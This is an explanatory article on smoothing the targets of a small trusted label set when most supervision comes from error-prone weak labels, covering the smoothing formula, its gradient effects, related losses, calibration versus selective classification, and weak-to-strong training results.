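# Label smoothing of trusted labels when the rest of the supervision is weak

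## What are trusted labels, weak labels and label smoothing?

Label smoothing is a small change to the targets used to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. In ordinary training, each example has a hard target, which puts all the probability on one class. Label smoothing takes some of that probability, commonly a tenth, and spreads it evenly over all the classes. Engineers usually smooth every label in a dataset the same way, but labels can differ in quality. A dataset may contain a few trusted labels, which someone has carefully checked, and many more weak labels, which come from an error-prone source such as a small model, a rule of thumb or a hurried annotator. Trusted labels are the least likely to be wrong, but the usual argument for smoothing only them is that hard targets can make a model overconfident even if every trusted label is right.

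### Targets and the smoothing formula

A neural classifier with K classes computes one score per class, z₁ to z_K, known as logits. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −Σ q_k log p_k, between these probabilities p and a target q. A one-hot (or hard) target has q = 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class, so the loss is −log p for the labelled class. This loss keeps falling as p rises towards 1, which softmax never reaches with finite scores.

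Label smoothing at rate α replaces the target y with

(1 − α)·y + α/K

for each class. With two classes and α = 0.1, the target 1 and 0 becomes 0.95 and 0.05. The loss is now smallest when the model gives the labelled class exactly 0.95. At that point it is about 0.199, and a model that goes on to 0.99 pays about 0.240, so extra confidence costs something. The formula also works with α below zero (negative label smoothing), which pushes the target past one-hot: α = −0.1 gives 1.05 and −0.05.

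A second convention is easy to confuse with the first. *Bag of Freebies for Training Object Detection Neural Networks* (2019) leaves 1 − ε on the labelled class and gives ε/(K − 1) to each of the wrong ones. With 1,000 classes the two conventions are nearly the same, since a setting of 0.1 leaves 0.9001 on the labelled class under the first and 0.9 under the second. With two classes the same setting leaves 0.95 under the first and 0.90 under the second, so the second moves twice as much probability to the wrong class. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) shows that a rate of ε under the first convention is equivalent to a rate of ε(K − 1)/K under the second. Below, α always means the rate under the first convention.

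### Where smoothing came from

Label smoothing comes from image recognition. Szegedy and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, proposed it as a regulariser, a way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. They worried that a network which learns to put full probability on every training label may not generalise, and that it becomes too overconfident to adapt. They tested smoothing at a rate of 0.1 on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-1 error, the share of images for which the model's first choice is wrong, fell from 23.1% to 22.8%, and top-5 error fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. These gains are small, but they were enough to make the method popular. They are single figures from a table in which each row adds one change to all the earlier ones, so they measure the effect of smoothing on top of one particular recipe.

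*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) collected some results from other fields that adopted label smoothing. In English-to-German translation, smoothing raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 25.3 to 25.8, but worsened perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92 (perplexity is lower when a model gives the reference text more probability). In one speech recognition system, the word error rate fell from 8.9 to 7.0 or below. None of these comparisons had a trusted part and a weak part. They applied smoothing to a whole dataset of ordinary quality, so they don't show whether it still helps when applied to only a tenth of a much noisier one.

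More recently, researchers have also used smoothing to handle doubtful labels. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, list it among the remedies for label uncertainty. Their motivating example is a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score a language model's answers. The annotators who make these comparisons disagree with each other and sometimes contradict themselves.

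### Why supervision is often mixed

Correct labels cost money, and for some tasks few people can supply them. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, divide imperfect supervision into incomplete, inexact and inaccurate kinds. Weak labels in this report are the inaccurate kind, where every example has a label but some of the labels are wrong.

The division into trusted and untrusted data follows Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*. In their example, a program labels images from web metadata to produce a large untrusted set, and experts annotate a small trusted set. They call the trusted set's share of the total the trusted fraction. The developer knows which set each example belongs to, but not which of the untrusted labels are wrong.

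Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested when it makes sense to buy both kinds of label. They priced a high-quality label at a notional $1 and a weak label, produced by a small language model, at $0.10. They then trained a larger model first on the weak labels and then on the high-quality ones. At a budget of $65, the best plan was to buy only weak labels. The best share of weak labels fell to 90% at $257, 30% at $1,025 and zero at $4,097. Mixed supervision is thus the right choice at middle budgets, which can buy some high-quality labels but not enough. The experiments used two-way language tasks whose correct answers already existed, so the prices only simulated scarcity.

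A harder form of scarcity motivates weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker one (the teacher). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Such systems were not available to study, so they let a weak model stand in for the human. They trained a small model on correct labels, used its predictions on fresh examples to train a large model, and trained a second copy of the large model on correct labels as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two:

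PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 80% of the time, the ceiling is 92% and the student reaches 86%, PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that training on weak labels did not lower its accuracy. PGR is more sensitive to the student's accuracy when the gap between teacher and ceiling is narrow. One extra point of accuracy raises PGR by 0.08 in this example, but would raise it by 0.5 if the ceiling were only two points above the teacher.

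In 2023, a GPT-4-class student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap on language benchmarks, but closer to a tenth on the comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Results have since improved considerably, at least on small models. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences for the best of several methods that two researchers had tuned by hand, and 0.97 for a method that AI agents had found. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported that the agents' best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding on new tasks. When the team tried one of the agents' ideas on a production model, any gain was within noise. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead learns which weak labels to trust, and students trained on only those labels match, and sometimes beat, students trained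 on correct labels.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still opens with the analogy to human supervision. But Burns and colleagues themselves warned that small models' mistakes may differ from those people will make, and that human errors may be easier for a student model to imitate.

PGR is also harder to interpret when the student trains on trusted labels, because those labels alone can raise the student above its teacher. A high PGR therefore does not show that the weak labels helped. Checking this calls for a baseline student trained only on trusted labels, which Hendrycks and colleagues included in their experiments.

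### Kinds of error

The noise rate e is the probability that a label is wrong. Noise is symmetric when it does not depend on the input and each of the K − 1 wrong classes has the same probability, e/(K − 1). Input-dependent noise is more likely on some inputs than on others.

Some papers state a corruption strength instead of a noise rate, and the two differ. The "uniform" corruption of Hendrycks and colleagues draws each corrupted label at random from all K classes, including the correct one. A strength of 0.2 therefore produces 18% wrong labels with ten classes and 10% with two.

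Smoothing has the same arithmetic. As Szegedy and colleagues noted, a smoothed target is the average of labels produced by keeping the original label with probability 1 − α and otherwise drawing a class at random. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss on the smoothed target equals the expected loss on these random labels. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) therefore describe smoothing as equivalent to injecting symmetric noise in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*. For two classes, smoothing with α = 0.1 is equivalent on average to flipping 5% of the labels.

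Burns and colleagues point out that the errors in their weak models' labels depend on the input, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise. If a labeller is wrong on a random fifth of all examples, about four in five labels are still right in any large group of similar examples, so a model that learns the majority label learns the correct one. If the labeller is instead always wrong on one recognisable fifth of the examples, the majority label in that group is wrong, and more labels from the same source only reinforce the error.

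### A worked case: choosing the better of two answers

Consider a developer who wants a model to judge which of two answers to a question is better. As in the reward models of Burns and colleagues, the model gives each answer one score, and softmax over the two scores yields the probability that each is the better one. The developer has 10,000 pairs of answers:

| | Pairs | Noise rate | Wrong labels |
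|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Weak | 9,000 | 20% | 1,800 |

At the prices Mallen and Belrose assumed, these labels would cost $1,900, and someone with that budget would do better to buy mostly trusted ones. The case makes sense if only 1,000 trusted labels are available, for instance because few experts have the time.

The kind of error in the weak labels matters a great deal. For example, a weak labeller might always prefer the longer answer, even though it is worse in a fifth of the pairs. If the trusted pairs are a fair sample, about 200 of them are in that fifth, along with 1,800 weakly labelled pairs whose labels are all wrong. Those 200 trusted labels are the only evidence against always preferring the longer answer, and the wrong labels outnumber them nine to one.

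Smoothing the trusted targets at α = 0.1 turns each 1 into 0.95. With the 20 wrong labels included, the average probability that trusted targets give to the truly better answer drops from 98% to 93.2%. Over all 10,000 pairs, it drops from 81.8% to 81.3%. A rate of 0.04 would give targets of 0.98 and 0.02, which matches how often the trusted labels are right, so the usual 0.1 overstates the chance that a trusted label is wrong. These figures describe only the targets and don't show how a model trained on them will behave.

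### Two places to smooth

The developer can smooth the trusted targets in the student's own training mix. The student then trains on 1,000 smoothed targets and 9,000 weak ones, so α affects the student directly.

The developer can also apply smoothing one step earlier, if the weak labels come from a teacher model trained on the trusted ones. The developer smooths the teacher's training targets, and the teacher then labels the other 9,000 pairs. In the standard weak-to-strong design, Burns and colleagues train the teacher on one half of the data and the student on the teacher's predictions for the other half. The student never trains on the trusted labels, so smoothing them can affect it only through those predictions. If the teacher passes on its probabilities, as it did for their language tasks and answer comparisons, making it less confident can shift all 9,000 targets. If it passes on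 only its preferred answer, smoothing matters only for pairs where it changes which answer that is.

Recent weak-to-strong work mostly applies selective smoothing to labels other than the trusted ones. One method that Wen and colleagues describe leaves the more learnable labels sharp and pulls the least learnable 40% towards 0.5, which is close to the reverse of smoothing the trusted labels. It reached a PGR of 0.62, but as part of a pipeline with several other components, including a round in which the strong model relabels the data.

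## How does softening a target stop a model from becoming overconfident?

Training adjusts a model's logits in small steps. The size and direction of each step depend on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as a logit rises. A softened target changes the gradient so that the steps stop at a finite level of confidence.

### Where the push on a logit stops

Putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

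L = ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − Σ q_k z_k

because the target q adds up to 1. The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is p_k and that of the second is q_k, so the gradient on each logit is the prediction minus the target:

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − q_k

With a one-hot target, the gradient on the labelled class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to that class. This is negative for any finite logits, so every gradient descent step raises that logit. The gradient shrinks as p rises (its magnitude is 0.1 at p = 0.9, 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999) but never reaches zero, so longer training keeps widening the gap between the labelled class's logit and the rest.

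A smoothed target gives the labelled class 1 − α + α/K and each other class α/K. All the gradients are zero once the predictions equal these values. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so the gap at that point is

ln((1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)) = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

For α = 0.1, this gap is ln 19 ≈ 2.94 with two classes, ln 91 ≈ 4.51 with ten and ln 9,001 ≈ 9.11 with a thousand. It is wider with more classes because each wrong class gets a smaller share of α. For the 1,000 trusted pairs of answers, the α of 0.04 that matches their accuracy would stop the gap at 3.89.

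The gradient reverses once the model's probability for the labelled class exceeds the smoothed target. If a two-class model gives the labelled class 99%, a one-hot target still pushes that class's logit up with a gradient of magnitude 0.01, while a smoothed target of 0.95 pushes it down with a gradient of magnitude 0.04.

In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) worked out the consequences for linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, ordinary training makes its weights grow without limit. With any α above zero, each example has one finite best logit. A single set of weights usually can't give every example that logit, so training gathers the logits as tightly as it can around that value. The direction of the weights then determines accuracy, and their length determines confidence. Their experiments used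 a penalty on squared logits instead of label smoothing. On features from a frozen image network, accuracy jumped when they added the penalty and then hardly changed with its strength. They leave open whether their account still applies when a network learns its features at the same time.

The gradient for an example depends only on that example's own target, so smoothing 1,000 trusted labels does not directly limit the model's confidence on 9,000 weak examples with hard labels. Because the two groups share the model's weights, training on the weak labels can also push the logit gap on trusted examples above 2.94, the point beyond which the smoothed targets start to reduce it.

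Smoothing only some labels can also change the model's answers. Hanselle and colleagues show that, for a linear model trained on squared error, smoothing every label multiplies the solution by 1 − α, which shrinks the outputs but does not change the choice between two classes. That solution is a weighted sum of the labels, so smoothing only the trusted ones at α = 0.1 cuts their contribution by a tenth and leaves the weak labels' contribution unchanged. Where the two disagree, this favours the weak labels. This last step is a derivation for a very simple model, and a neural network trained with cross-entropy may behave differently.

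### Two ways to split the loss

The smoothed loss is the sum of an ordinary loss and a penalty:

L = (1 − α)·H(y, p) + α·KL(u‖p) + α ln K

Here H(y, p) is cross-entropy on the original label, u is the uniform distribution, and KL(u‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from u to the prediction:

KL(u‖p) = Σ (1/K) ln((1/K) / p_k)

The second part of the loss is zero when the model gives every class the same probability, and it grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. The constant α ln K has no effect on training. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) describes the first part as reduced supervision from the data and the second as a regulariser. With two classes and α = 0.1, moving from 95% to 99% on the labelled class lowers the first part by 0.037 and raises the second by 0.078.

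The penalty, KL(u‖p), eventually outweighs the gain from cross-entropy because it grows almost in proportion to the logits. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) shows that, up to constants, a linear penalty on the distances between the top logit and the others bounds KL(u‖p) from both sides. The remaining gain from cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as these distances grow.

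Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, split the same loss differently, into cross-entropy at full weight plus

α·(z_labelled − mean of all logits)

This extra term pushes the labelled logit down with a constant force of α(1 − 1/K), which is 0.05 for two classes at α = 0.1. Cross-entropy pushes it up with a force of 1 − p, so the two forces balance at p = 0.95, as before.

Since the force is constant, it also acts when the model is wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this "error amplification", because it holds down the correct class's logit while a wrong class has the highest one. This could matter for trusted labels, which are most useful where the model has learned a mistake from weak labels. But the effect on each step is modest. If the model gives the trusted answer a probability of only 10%, a one-hot target pushes that answer's logit up with a force of 0.90 and a smoothed target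 with 0.85, so smoothing slows the correction by about 6% but doesn't reverse it.

To measure the two effects separately, Zhou and colleagues trained a small vision transformer (an image model) on ImageNet. Accuracy was 74.21% without smoothing and 75.91% with it. It was 75.98% with only the part of the term that restrains correct predictions, and 73.63% with only the part that amplifies errors. The last figure suggests the error-amplifying part does some harm, but dropping it from the full term raised accuracy by only 0.07 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Their method, MaxSup, penalises the highest logit instead of the labelled one. In repeated runs it reached 76.49%, against 76.08% for smoothing.

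### The confidence penalty

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, left the target hard and penalised confidence directly. Their loss is

L = −ln p_labelled − β·H(p)

where H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k is the entropy of the prediction, which is low when the model is sure, and β sets the strength. The divergence KL(p‖u) equals ln K − H(p), so subtracting β times the entropy is the same as adding β times that divergence, apart from a constant. Label smoothing uses KL(u‖p), with the two distributions the other way round.

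The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters most for very confident predictions. With two classes, as the model's confidence goes from 95% to 99% and then 99.99%, KL(u‖p) rises from 0.83 to 1.61 and then 3.91. KL(p‖u) rises only from 0.49 to 0.64 and then 0.69, and can never exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The confidence penalty still has a finite stopping point, because the gradient from the hard target shrinks even faster than the penalty's. But if a model goes past that point, the gradient back towards it is weak.

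Pereyra and colleagues compared the two on several benchmarks, with these results on the test sets:

| Task and measure | Dropout only | With smoothing | With confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% |
| Penn Treebank text, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 |
| TIMIT speech, phoneme error | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% |

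Dropout, the baseline, randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Higher scores are better only for BLEU. Neither method was best on every task. Smoothing was easier to tune, since the best rate was 0.1 on every task here except speech, where it was 0.2, while the best β ranged from 0.1 to 2.5.

Beck and colleagues partly explain such close results. They argue that accuracy depends little on the exact form of the penalty, as long as it is convex in the logits, meaning its slope never falls as the logits grow. The confidence penalty levels off, so it isn't convex and their proofs don't cover it.

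### What happens inside the network

A network's last layer computes the logit for each class by comparing the activations of the layer before it with that class's weights, which Müller and colleagues call a template. A higher logit roughly means that the activations are closer to the template. The loss on a smoothed target is lowest when the correct class has a high logit and all the other classes have equally low ones. Training therefore moves each example's activations close to its own class's template and equally far from all the others.

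In 2019 Müller and colleagues visualized this by picking three classes and projecting the activations onto the plane through their templates. The examples formed broad clusters with hard targets, but with α = 0.1 the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. The pattern appeared in three networks on three image datasets, although smoothing never changed accuracy by more than 0.6 points. On images the network hadn't trained on, the clusters spread out again towards the centre, so tight clusters in training don't mean that the model gives every new image the same confidence.

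The even spacing removes information about which classes resemble each other. Müller and colleagues studied images of two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench. With hard targets, the images varied continuously between the poodles and the tench, so one could measure how much each poodle looked like a tench. With smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc, all about equally far from the tench.

They also estimated the mutual information between 600 training images from two classes and the difference between those classes' logits. This measures how well one could identify an image from its logits, and its maximum is ln 600 ≈ 6.4. With smoothing, it fell late in training to just above ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the value at which the logits reveal only the image's class. Another model can therefore learn less from such a network's outputs.

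More recent measurements are consistent with this. Zhou and colleagues found that smoothing cut a measure of variation within classes from 0.311 to 0.263 on ImageNet's training images. When they trained a new linear classifier on the network's features for a different dataset, smoothing lowered its accuracy from 81.4% to 74.6%. MaxSup kept most of the variation (0.293) and nearly all of the accuracy (81.0%).

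These experiments smoothed every label and used many classes, so their results apply only partly to a small trusted set. A model that chooses between two answers has only one wrong class, so it has no resemblances among wrong classes to lose. Smoothing can still erase the difference between a clear case and a close one, because it gives both the same target of 0.95. Müller and colleagues also point out a geometric limit. Their translation model had about 30,000 output tokens but only 512 dimensions in its penultimate layer, too few for all the templates to be equally far apart.

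### Uneven smoothing and ranges of targets

One remedy is to divide the softened probability unevenly. *Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2025) keeps the labelled class at 1 − α and learns how to divide the remaining α among the wrong classes. Each class has its own learned shares, which start out equal. Training the shares with ordinary cross-entropy would push all of a class's α onto a single wrong class, so the method uses two losses. One trains the network with the shares held fixed. The other swaps prediction and target, and trains only the shares.

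On CIFAR-10, the learned shares for dogs were weighted towards cats. On a dataset of clothing images, the clusters stayed compact, but similar classes were again closer together than dissimilar ones. Accuracy on that dataset was 83.8%, compared with 82.6% with uniform smoothing and 82.2% with hard targets. On three text datasets, the gain over uniform smoothing was only 0.03 to 0.4 points.

With two classes, this method has nothing to learn, because all of α goes to the only wrong class.

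Label relaxation addresses a different problem, which is that smoothing penalises predictions for being "overly correct" (Lienen and Hüllermeier, 2021, *From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation*). For example, a model that correctly gives the labelled class a probability of 99% is penalised if the smoothed target is lower. Label relaxation replaces the single target with a set containing every distribution that gives the wrong classes at most α in total. If the prediction is in the set, the loss is zero. Otherwise, the prediction is compared with a target that gives the labelled class 1 − α and divides α among the wrong classes in the proportions the model already predicts. The loss is the divergence from that target to the prediction. This also lets the model treat some wrong classes as more likely than others.

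The four losses differ most clearly in how hard they push the labelled logit up. The figures below are for two classes and α = 0.1, with β set to 0.358 so that the confidence penalty also stops pushing up at 95%. A negative value means the loss pushes the logit down.

| Model's probability for the label | One-hot | Smoothing | Confidence penalty | Label relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
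| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.006 | 0 |

Relaxation stops raising the model's confidence once it reaches 90%, and never lowers it. So if hard weak labels drive the shared weights towards certainty, relaxed trusted labels won't counteract them, whereas smoothed ones will. Unlike smoothing, though, relaxation doesn't penalize a model for being 98% sure of labels that are right 98% of the time.

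*From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation* reports that, on four image datasets, smoothing ranked somewhat better on accuracy and relaxation clearly better on calibration. Both methods remain in use, for example in the benchmark of *probly* (2026), a software library for models that estimate their own uncertainty, each with a setting of 0.1.

Later work has extended relaxation to doubtful labels. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) widens the set to include other plausible classes, in case the given label is wrong. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) starts from targets that are already soft, such as a teacher's predictions, and treats the top class's probability as a minimum, so a weak label of 0.8 allows any probability from 0.8 to 1. A one-hot trusted label stays one-hot under this rule, but if the developer first smooths it to 0.95, the target becomes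 "at least 0.95".

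## Does smoothing make a model's confidence more reliable?

Smoothing lowers a model's confidence. In experiments on ordinary, mostly correct labels, it has usually improved calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. But it has also usually made confidence less useful for telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, which is what selective classification uses it for.

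### Two meanings of reliable

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 600 answers with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 400 with 70% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. This model is overconfident, but an underconfident one could have the same ECE, because the formula uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy.

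In selective classification, the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and a person or another system handles the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A good model's risk falls quickly as the threshold rises. Only the order of the confidences matters here, because the threshold can be set to any value.

A model can be well calibrated without ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*, give the example of a two-class model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Conversely, *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a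 benchmark for finding shadows in overhead images, points out that the curve of risk against coverage stays the same if a model gives a correct pixel a confidence of 0.55 instead of 0.99, as long as the order of the pixels doesn't change. When the benchmark's models were applied to new places, a measure that uses the probabilities themselves deteriorated 2.3 times as much as one based only on the order.

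### Smoothing and temperature scaling

The usual alternative to smoothing is temperature scaling. After training with hard targets, the developer divides all the logits by a single number T, chosen to maximize likelihood on held-out labelled data. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) calls this the most widely deployed method for calibrating a finished network. A T above 1 lowers confidence. With two classes, T = 1.9 turns 99% into about 92%. Temperature scaling never changes which class ranks first, so it does not affect accuracy.

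In 2019 Müller and colleagues compared the two methods by ECE:

| Task | Hard targets | Hard targets, then temperature scaling | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet images | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (α = 0.1) |

Smoothing removed between half and five sixths of the calibration error, but temperature scaling did at least as well on every task. The difference was substantial only on ImageNet, where α had not been tuned extensively. On CIFAR-10, *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) likewise found that smoothing gave better calibration than hard targets without temperature scaling, and that temperature scaling then made the hard-target model as well calibrated as the smoothed one or slightly better.

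The translation experiment shows why ECE alone can mislead. The smoothed model had a low ECE, but the hard-target model gave the reference text a higher likelihood at every temperature Müller and colleagues tried. As Singh and colleagues explain, likelihood reflects both calibration and how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. A well-calibrated model with a worse likelihood may therefore have lost some of that separation, though the translation experiment didn't test for this.

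Smoothing also improved calibration on harder images. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues tested networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and found an ECE of 0.260 with hard targets and 0.158 with smoothing (their text gives 0.174 for smoothing, which doesn't change the conclusion). Error rates were almost the same. Noisy training labels and language models raise further complications.

Temperature scaling needs correct held-out labels, which is a drawback when good labels are scarce. If a developer fits T on weak labels, the model's confidence will match how often it agrees with the weak labeller. A model that had copied all of the labeller's mistakes would then look almost perfectly accurate. Of the 1,000 trusted pairs, the developer might hold out 200. That is enough to estimate an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of about two percentage points, and fitting T requires estimating only one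 number. Smoothing has the same drawback, since choosing α well also takes some correct labels.

### How smoothing causes underconfidence

As Xia and colleagues point out, smoothing trains a model to predict a softened version of the true probabilities. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model has learned this perfectly, its confidence after smoothing will be

(1 − α)·p + α/K

which is too low by α(p − 1/K). With two classes, an answer that is right 98% of the time gets a confidence of 93.2% at α = 0.1 and 83.6% at α = 0.3. A model that fits its data well is therefore underconfident for any α above zero.

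Smoothing improved calibration in the experiments above because those networks fell short of this ideal fit and had become much more confident than they were accurate. Smoothing removed part of that excess confidence, and the right α depends on how large the excess is. If α is too large, the model becomes underconfident, and its ECE can be higher than with hard targets.

It is no longer safe to assume that a network starts out overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image models with three older ones and found that the newer ones were consistently underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% compared with 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 compared with 0.038). Xia and colleagues list ConvNeXt's public training recipe among those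 that use label smoothing, so smoothing may partly explain its underconfidence. But Hekler and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, and they mention architecture, pretraining data and other regularisation as possible causes. Whatever the cause, smoothing such a model further would probably worsen its calibration.

Temperature scaling can correct underconfidence as well as overconfidence, since a T below 1 raises confidence. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. It is less dependable when the inputs change after the developer fits T. Corrupted images tend to push models toward overconfidence, which partly cancels their original underconfidence, so a correction fitted on clean images raises confidence too much. For EVA, another of the newer models, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of corruption.

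### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The first warnings about ranking came from studies of calibration methods in general. Singh and colleagues measured ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In one of their examples, smoothing improved ECE from 4.80% to 3.93% but cut AUROC from 90% to 78%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that many popular calibration methods, including smoothing, make it harder to detect a model's mistakes. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023), responding to an earlier version of that work, argued that calibration can help on some tasks with the right technique. That may well be true of calibration in general, but it does not justify uniform smoothing.

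Xia and colleagues then tested smoothing on its own. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S), and a third network to label every pixel of the street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset. Within each comparison, they changed only α. They left out popular techniques that blend training images and their labels, because these also soften the targets. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its top class.

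In all three networks, ranking got worse as α rose. Smoothing slightly reduced risk when the ImageNet models answered nearly everything, but hard targets soon did better as coverage fell. If a user tolerates an error rate of only 1% among accepted answers, the smoothed ImageNet models can answer almost nothing. Their most confident answers already include too many mistakes, so raising the confidence threshold doesn't help.

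The effect was stronger on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, and counted the mistakes among the 9,088 images (10%) on which each model was most confident:

| α | ResNet-50, all mistakes | ResNet-50, on sketches | ViT-S, all mistakes | ViT-S, on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 (1.8%) | 74 | 125 (1.4%) | 35 |
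| 0.1 | 470 (5.2%) | 296 | 260 (2.9%) | 102 |
| 0.2 | 774 (8.5%) | 549 | 357 (3.9%) | 161 |
| 0.3 | 905 (10.0%) | 647 | 548 (6.0%) | 294 |

At the usual smoothing rate of 0.1, the ResNet-50 made nearly three times as many confident mistakes as it did with hard targets, even though smoothing lowered its error rate over the whole mixture.

Most of these results come from tasks with many classes. For two classes, Xia and colleagues ran small tests on bank marketing records, online shopping sessions and film reviews. Smoothing worsened the ranking in all three, but they used α = 0.6, which gives targets of 0.7 and 0.3. The effect seemed weaker on the two tabular datasets, which they attributed to the data being easier to fit. These tests are some evidence that smoothing harms ranking with two classes, but they don't show how much harm a rate of 0.1 would do.

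Many developers may have this problem without knowing it, because public recipes for EfficientNet, DeiT and Swin Transformer use smoothing and papers on ImageNet models don't always mention it. Xia and colleagues suggest that smoothing partly explains why some very accurate models did poorly at selective classification in large benchmarks. In 2026 Beck and colleagues also named selective classification as a setting where smoothing can cause problems.

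### Why the ranking gets worse

Singh and colleagues argued that smoothing harms separation because it squeezes all the confidences together. That can't be the whole explanation, because squeezing preserves their order. If a model learned the softened probabilities perfectly, a higher p would still mean a higher (1 − α)·p + α/K. For the ranking to change, smoothing has to affect right and wrong answers differently.

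Xia and colleagues looked for this difference in the gradients. They subtracted the gradient under hard targets from the gradient under smoothed ones, which leaves only what smoothing adds. For the top logit, the result is

α·(1 − P_error) − α/K

where P_error is the probability that the model's top answer is wrong. A positive value means that smoothing pushes the top logit down. The push is strongest when the model is probably right and weakens as a mistake becomes more likely. With two classes it vanishes at P_error = 0.5, and beyond that point it reverses.

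For example, suppose a two-class model is 95% confident on two inputs, but has a 98% chance of being right on the first and only 60% on the second. With α = 0.1, smoothing adds a downward push of 0.048 on the first and 0.010 on the second, so it holds confidence down more on the input where the model is more likely to be right. This can happen only where the model fits some parts of the data better than others, which may be why smoothing did the most harm on the sketches.

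The added push is only part of the total, however. With hard targets, training would on average raise the first top logit by 0.03 and lower the second by 0.35, separating them by 0.38. With smoothing, it lowers them by 0.018 and 0.36, separating them by 0.342. Training still separates the two in the right direction, but a tenth more slowly, and in general smoothing multiplies the separation by 1 − α. This explains the direction of the effect, but a tenth less separation per step doesn't obviously explain nearly three times as many confident mistakes, unless the effect compounds over a long training run.

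Some direct evidence supports it, though. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so two predictions can have the same top probability but different top logits. Xia and colleagues compared predictions with equal top probabilities on images outside the training set. In the smoothed models, wrong answers tended to have higher top logits than right ones. In the models trained with hard targets, right and wrong answers had similar top logits.

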